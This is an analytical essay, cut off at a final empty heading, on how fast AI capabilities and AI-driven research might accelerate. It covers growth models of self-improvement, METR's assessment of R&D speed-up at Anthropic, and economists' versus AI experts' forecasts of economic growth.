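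In October, OpenAI released proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems, and the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation.

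This is an extraordinary jump in the number of famous problems solved, but that number has to stay near zero until AI can do what the best mathematicians have failed to do, however quickly AI is improving below that level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* keeps such cases separate because every measure that starts at zero must leave zero once, whereas a jump in an existing curve is rare. The aeroplanes of 1903 to 1919 were in the same position.

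FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems, gives a better view of what happened below the threshold. Epoch AI, which runs it, describes its top tier as research-level mathematics. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, according to QbitAI. In terms of odds, this is a rise from 1 to 19 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, or nearly 800-fold in 14 months. If the odds had grown by the same factor every month, that factor would be about 1.6, and the scores would have gone like this (only the first and last rows are actual results):

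| Months after launch | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

Suppose the odds of solving much harder problems also grow by a factor of 1.6 a month, which compounds to about 17 over half a year. AI systems that solved one of a list of famous problems in the first half of a year would then solve about 17 in the second half, with no change in the rate of improvement. The real odds may not have grown so evenly, and nobody knows whether the odds for the hardest problems grow like those for test problems. But a burst of solutions on this scale doesn't require a jump in ability.

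The order of events also suggests that abilities rose steadily past a threshold. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2024, though some problems took them up to three days. Gold came a year later, followed by the Erdős conjecture in May 2026 and the most famous problems only in October and November. Christiano's argument predicts this sequence, in which slightly worse systems come first. Two companies also reached the 3-SAT result in the same month, which would be unlikely if it depended on one project's private breakthrough.

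Part of the rise may reflect more effort rather than more ability. A company that uses its best model and a lot of computing power on famous problems will solve more of them than one that sells the same model to programmers. The best evidence would be the scores of successive internal models on one fixed set of unsolved problems, with the same computing power for each attempt. Unlike the published proofs, a large gain between two consecutive models on that set would show a real jump in ability.

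Yudkowsky's point about hindsight still holds. FrontierMath scores rose before the famous proofs came, but AI settled the Riemann hypothesis only sixteen months after the first Olympiad gold medals. People who judged AI by whether it had solved any great problem would have had about half a year's notice.

### What a fast takeoff predicts before it starts

Defenders of a fast takeoff can reply that the decisive jump should come only once AI does AI research, and that until then they have no reason to expect a break from the ordinary trend. Bostrom's formula gives some support to this reply, since explosive growth can look much like steady improvement for years.

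The reply covers only part of what Yudkowsky claimed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as calling self-improvement the biggest source of a possible jump but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He also thought general intelligence might have a threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Language models have passed through a wide range of general ability since 2020 without an obvious break, which is some evidence against such a threshold. It could still lie higher, but each further year of smooth gains makes this less plausible.

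Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up a little before it speeds up a lot. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace looks like the first stage of that, but the start of a much faster rise would look the same. Fermi's team could tell a slow rise from a much faster one in its nuclear pile only because it had measured how many new fissions each fission caused on average.

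## Whether AI research speeds itself up

Nobody can calculate the point at which AI research would sustain itself, the way Fermi calculated how many layers his pile would need to sustain a reaction. But people can estimate how much software improves as research effort accumulates, and from that whether each round of improvement is enough to sustain the next. Yudkowsky asked economists for roughly this in 2013. Most attempts since then use equations that economists wrote to explain ordinary growth. In November 2026, an outside group also estimated how much AI was already speeding up research inside one leading company.

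### A growth model for self-improvement

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord traces the borrowing in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. In his equations, population and technology both head for infinity on a definite date, as in von Foerster's curve. Two years later Charles Jones proposed a model in which this is much harder:

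d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If β is above zero, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population kept growing.

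AI changes *L*. If software does the research, the supply of researchers is the amount of compute, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, *A*. Better software then adds researchers without anybody having to be born or trained. Putting *L* = *C*·*A* into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Long before the recent papers on AI, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Moravec (in 1999) built models in which AI labour speeds up Moore's Law.

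The condition on *r* also follows from simple arithmetic. One doubling of software requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling requires the same factor again, starting from a larger total, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort. But software that is twice as efficient supplies effort twice as fast on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

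times as long as the last. If *r* is 2, that is 0.71, and the doublings keep getting shorter. Endless doublings would fit into 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, times the length of the first. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings completed | Years if *r* = 2 | Years if *r* = 1 | Years if *r* = 0.5 |
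|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 1,023 |

These figures assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If researchers get in each other's way, the dividing line stays at 1, but doubling times change more gradually. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 2, for instance, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last.

Tom Davidson, whose model of a gradual takeoff came up earlier, has co-written several papers on this question. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth assumed that AI already does all AI research and asked whether progress would then accelerate. Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that people and AI both do the research, with AI's share rising as software improves. In 2026, Davidson and others modeled AI research as part of a whole economy, where advances in one sector help the others. This brings the engineers' question close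 to Hanson's 1998 model, in which the economy starts producing its own workers.

It also has the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in Hanson's model. *A* measures efficiency, so doubling it gives a company twice as many researchers, but they are no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

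### What the formula leaves out

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Suppose labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. A hundred times as much labour on the same chips then produces only ten times as much research. Doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by only 1.41, so *r* has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If labour is an even poorer substitute for experiments, extra AI researchers soon have nothing useful to do. But better software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would lower the threshold for *r* again.

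Diminishing returns are already part of *r*, but *r* may not stay constant. For example, developers can remove duplicate pages from their training text only once. Some past gains may also have depended on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer saves far more compute at large scale than at small scale. An *r* estimated while compute was growing about fourfold a year could therefore be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

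Ord's main concern is the *generation time*, his term for how long it takes to get from a new system to the successor it helps to build. If this can't fall below some fixed length, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation. In the example with *r* at 2, the fifth doubling takes three months. If training a new model also takes three months and each new model brings one doubling, progress then stays at four doublings a year, which is still a sixteenfold gain in efficiency every year. Some improvements, such as better ways of running a finished model, need no retraining and could have a shorter generation time.

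Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Software that doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third speeds up without limit, but its level is always finite. Ord shows that the usual equation, with *A* raised to a fixed power, rules out this possibility, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it becomes infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling out and exploding leaves out many cases between exponential and infinite growth too.

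Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real curve to become vertical. There is presumably some limit to how efficient software can be on a given chip. An explosive curve may fit very closely well below that limit, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. The formula can't show how far away the limit is, which matters as much as whether *r* exceeds 1.

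### More researchers or better ones

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute.

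In his model the tasks depend on each other, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone, even with unlimited compute. The number σ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The ceiling is about 6 times at half the tasks and about 370 times at 90% of them. Greater efficiency therefore achieves little by itself once research nears the ceiling. Greater capability also fails by itself, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. If the chips supply as much labour as ten times the human staff, total research can't exceed eleven times the human level.

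A self-sustaining explosion on fixed compute and staff therefore needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, with data on how long research and software tasks take people.

| | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval |
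|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates pass, but the one for efficiency passes only narrowly. When he drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them.

If *r* were 1.07, the acceleration would also start slowly. In the simple formula, each doubling would take 96% as long as the last, so ten doublings that take ten years at *r* = 1 would take a little over eight. An outside observer might not notice the difference for years.

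The 49% is probably somewhat high as a forecast, because Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. His capability estimate also relies on time horizons, which are biased towards tidy tasks. His model is more useful for showing which measurements matter. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning everything else would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

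### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These models use public data from a mix of companies, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses one company's internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the details. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

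METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

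| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and favour a figure nearer 1.4. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and a figure nearer 1.9 would be favoured.

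METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that AI soon might.

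The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably METR's most important conclusion for the future and one of the hardest to assess from outside. METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff did not fully agree.

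METR disclosed other problems. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it might later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's own estimates were not far off. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate only slightly under two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the public version gave little indication that the estimate was so close to two.

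The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

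The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. He also thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out the simplest alternative explanation, a single jump when the Mythos models arrived.

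Even if the factor of two is right, it does not show that *r* is above 1. When AI takes over part of the research, effort rises and progress speeds up at any value of *r*. If *r* is low, the faster pace then uses up the easy ideas and progress slows again. Better evidence of an explosion would be progress that kept accelerating, without more chips, after AI was already doing nearly all the research. Nobody has been able to observe that yet.

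### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Doubling overall progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two, because capability grows through both better software and more training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, its progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figure, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

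She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress. With compute unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up rises to perhaps ten times. Each researcher would have to do about ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve the same speed-up, because they would duplicate each other's work. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

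The estimates of ten and twelve are encouragingly close, but neither is solid. Cotra calls hers very uncertain, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR learned this from an earlier trial, summarised in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced programmers in early 2025 took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. When a second trial began that August, many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. They probably gained the most from AI, so the trial was likely to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

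Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, even though coding is only part of the job. His argument, which some of his METR colleagues disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose.

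At the end of November, METR tried a study design in which everyone works with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

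The experiment compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. It also covers only one task, which has a clear score. A researcher at Anthropic first has to decide what is worth trying, and AI did poorly at that sort of judgement in METR's other November tests. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when choosing a new research direction. This small experiment can't confirm a tenfold speed-up in research as a whole. But because it used random assignment, it is better evidence than the staff's own estimates for the narrower claim that newer models make this kind of work faster.

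### A loop inside a very large firm

The position of leading AI companies fits the engineering view. Anthropic in 2026 looks more like Hanson's imaginary UberTool than anything he could point to in 2008. Its main product helps build the next version, and the company keeps the details of how well this works private. Yudkowsky calculated that a firm producing 1% of the technology it uses would gain almost nothing from faster researchers, but a frontier AI company produces a much larger share. As Ord notes, faster self-improvement would also widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

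Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and its AI still needs a large staff of researchers to direct it. In Cotra's calculation, making those researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because they still have to wait for experiments and new ideas get harder to find. Hanson could reasonably say that feedback works this way in any industry. Tadepalli mentions that OpenAI also reports that AI is speeding up its research, so the feedback loop isn't confined to one company. Nobody in 2008 described several large companies each running such a loop, a few months apart. If the speed-up grows, differences in how much AI speeds up each company's research may matter more than the current gaps between their models.

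### The forecasts of November 2026

Within a week of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, redid its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that speedup by November below 4%.

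All of them now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather have only this AI than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Several methods lead to similar dates.

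| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The methods share their inputs, most of which come from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the largest influence on their forecasts. Their full model had also just failed badly, and they could not work out why. Keeping only the runs that fit the new figure is a sensible update if the model's structure is right, but the failure is a reason to doubt that structure. Their second method depends on judgement, the ability METR found weakest in its tests.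 A small shortfall there could delay the result considerably if the last tasks left to humans hold back all the others, as in Tadepalli's model.

Christiano is also worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He had been the main defender of gradual takeoff, and this outcome would be hard to reconcile with his own definition of it. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and growth quickly accelerated, the world economy would double in one year without having first doubled over four.

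Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He gave slightly better than even odds that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion over the next three years at 10% to 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040.

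Erdil doubted that better software could sustain the feedback loop through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data, though he did not deny that AI helps AI research. He gave ten years of progress in six months as an example of what the explosion would involve. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient in eleven years. At that rate, ten years of software progress is roughly a factor of 9,000, or thirteen doublings. If the loop stopped after five doublings, it would have delivered less than four years' worth. To match ten years of *total* progress, software would also have to make up for the chips that companies would have added over those ten years.

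Data is also a weak point for those who expect fast progress. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that better training text has come mainly from better filtering and synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI that replaces them could do it too.

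His reply is convincing about finding measures for parts of the work but less convincing about fixed data, since nobody knows how much progress filtering and synthetic text can bring without new material from the world. Researchers, human or artificial, can also improve a model on a chosen measure while missing a better direction. The Transformer began as a way to improve machine translation, and its translation scores gave little indication of what else it would do.

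Kokotajlo and Erdil could both learn a lot from knowing how fast frontier software is becoming more efficient. This rate is also the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

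## How fast new abilities change the economy

AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as training ends. Most other employers take far longer to change how they work, so a forecast of AI's abilities doesn't directly predict its economic effects. Sarma and colleagues give an extreme example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Wording explains some of the 69-year gap, since framing a single question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The rest suggests that the researchers expected adoption to be very slow, even after machines outperformed people at every task.

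### Why many economists expect slow change

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel prize winner, looked for early signs of explosive economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He asked how easily computing can replace the other things that go into production. If it replaces them easily, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, capital takes a growing share of national income, and growth speeds up. If it doesn't, computing becomes a small part of their spending as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind on economic data, and five counted against an approaching singularity. The other two, one of which was a rise in capital's share of income, pointed towards a singularity, but at the existing rate of change it would be about a century away.

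Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known estimate of a small economic effect from AI that year. Cunningham (2025) sets out his inputs in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of these automated tasks by an average of 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and since labour is a little over half of total costs, the saving for the whole economy is 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure.

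The 23% in Acemoglu's formula comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what language models can do profitably. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68% *a year*, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster research, which people who expect explosive growth think will produce most of it. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as the effect of AI much like that of 2023 on an economy that otherwise stays the same.

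The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They separated four stages, which are inventing a method, building a useful product with it, getting people to try the product, and reorganising work around it. Progress at the first stage can be very fast without speeding up the last, because organisations, laws and habits change at their own pace. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument allows for AI to keep improving, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't refute it.

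### A limit from the slowest tasks

Slow adoption is a delay, and delays end. Weak links are a different obstacle, because they would limit growth even if every firm adopted AI immediately. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work in equal measure, and write *a* and *b* for how much of each it can do:

output = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

With *a* and *b* both at 1, output is 1. If AI improves only the first kind of work, raising *a* to 10 brings output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 brings output to 1.98. Even making *a* infinite only doubles output, because the other half of the work still limits it.

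The general version, from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of total costs that went to those tasks, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks, which Tadepalli set at 0.61 for AI research. In the example above, *s* and σ are both 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

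| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (roughly all mental work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Free and unlimited software would make the economy about 1% richer, and making every kind of mental work infinitely productive would increase output by less than a fifth. The numbers in the last column are very different, so the argument depends heavily on σ. If σ were 1, making just one task infinitely productive would make output infinite.

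Jones and Tonetti then model automation that continues over time, with machines producing new ideas as well as goods, and new ideas leading to more automation. They first estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in the United States in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in *total factor productivity* (the output growth that more workers and more capital don't explain). By this account, automation has driven growth for a long time without causing explosive growth.

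Jones and Tonetti forecast that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person will rise from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In a second forecast, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which they put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will likely still do for decades include looking after a confused dementia patient overnight and rewiring an old building.

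The historical data behind these forecasts is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also chose the 0.5% figure themselves. The slow forecast assumes that AI will be like the average machine since 1950, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that assumption. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the assumption in a version of the model whose fastest case reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

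Hanson's own 1998 equation multiplies its inputs together, which in the weak-link model amounts to assuming a σ of 1. His economy could therefore still double every 27 months when customers insisted on a human being for some services. With a σ of 0.3, the same insistence would eventually bring growth almost to a halt. His fast growth depends on either machines that can do every job or an economy that can easily manage without the jobs they can't do.

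### If machines can do every task

The limit disappears if every task improves. In the two-task example, raising both *a* and *b* to 10 multiplies output by 10, and raising both to 100 multiplies it by 100. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

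Erdil and Besiroglu's main reason for thinking that AI could cause explosive growth comes from the growth theory that Jones helped to build. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it can do everything twice over, so output doubles. But twice as many workers also have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, so output more than doubles. This process is slow now because the number of people grows slowly. AI workers would remove that limit, as they do in Hanson's 1998 model. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most of them unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Still, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, provided that somebody builds such AI.

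They also pointed out that automating much of the work quickly would by itself produce very fast growth for a while. Jones and Tonetti's numbers support this. If 95% of work became infinitely productive and σ is 0.3, output would grow to 3.6 times its original size. Spread over sixty years, that adds about 2% a year, which people would notice only gradually. Spread over ten, it adds almost 14% a year. The other 5% of work limits how large output can get, but not how fast it gets there. Productivity wouldn't actually be infinite, so the real figures would be lower.

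Removing most of the physical bottlenecks requires robots. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) distinguishes three views of what would happen to fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft if AI could do all the intellectual work in them by 2028. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the "slow" view, AI must automate factories, chips and the rest of its supply chain before progress becomes self-reinforcing. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but with visible physical changes along the way. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and AI keeps rich countries growing at 2% a year for longer or perhaps adds half a percentage point.

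Cotra thinks many people who expect general AI soon but aren't worried by it hold the third view. If so, two people can agree that such AI will arrive in 2028 and still expect very different economies in 2035. Her slow view also includes much of the weak-link argument, since physical bottlenecks determine the timing. She differs from Jones and Tonetti over how long machines will take to remove those bottlenecks.

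### Economists and AI insiders compared

Cunningham, an economist, collected fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds at most 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, it adds 18 and 30 points. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some refer to productivity and others to output, but this hardly matters given the size of the gap.

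The 30% growth forecast comes from Epoch AI, and the 18% one from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose scenario has machines doing all work within twenty years and wages falling by about 85%. Both forecasts assume that AI comes to do nearly everything, while the low ones mostly assume that it does a limited list of tasks. This split is not simply between professions, since Korinek and Suh are economists too. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes Acemoglu as seeing a wall between easy and hard tasks, and Korinek as seeing a slope that AI will keep climbing. Erdil, the Epoch model's lead author, said that he did not personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

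The Forecasting Research Institute tested the same question more directly in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants, including 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, forecast American economic growth twice, once based on their own expectations about AI and once assuming rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth.

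| Group | Around 2030, own expectations | Around 2030, rapid AI | Around 2050, own expectations | Around 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Even the AI experts expected nothing close to explosive economic growth. The institute found that most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect an economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. It presented this as evidence against Cunningham, who had argued that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. Both may be right, Cunningham about published forecasts, which assume very different kinds of AI, and the institute about its survey, which asked everyone to consider the same kind.

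Weak links alone don't easily explain the economists' 3.5%, since the scenario has already removed most of them. Their written reasons were mainly about time, and included decades of delay with earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and how long it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. The economists were also much less certain here, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. The survey had told them that regulation and social norms might delay the use of AI, which was fair but may have encouraged low answers.

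### The record up to December 2026

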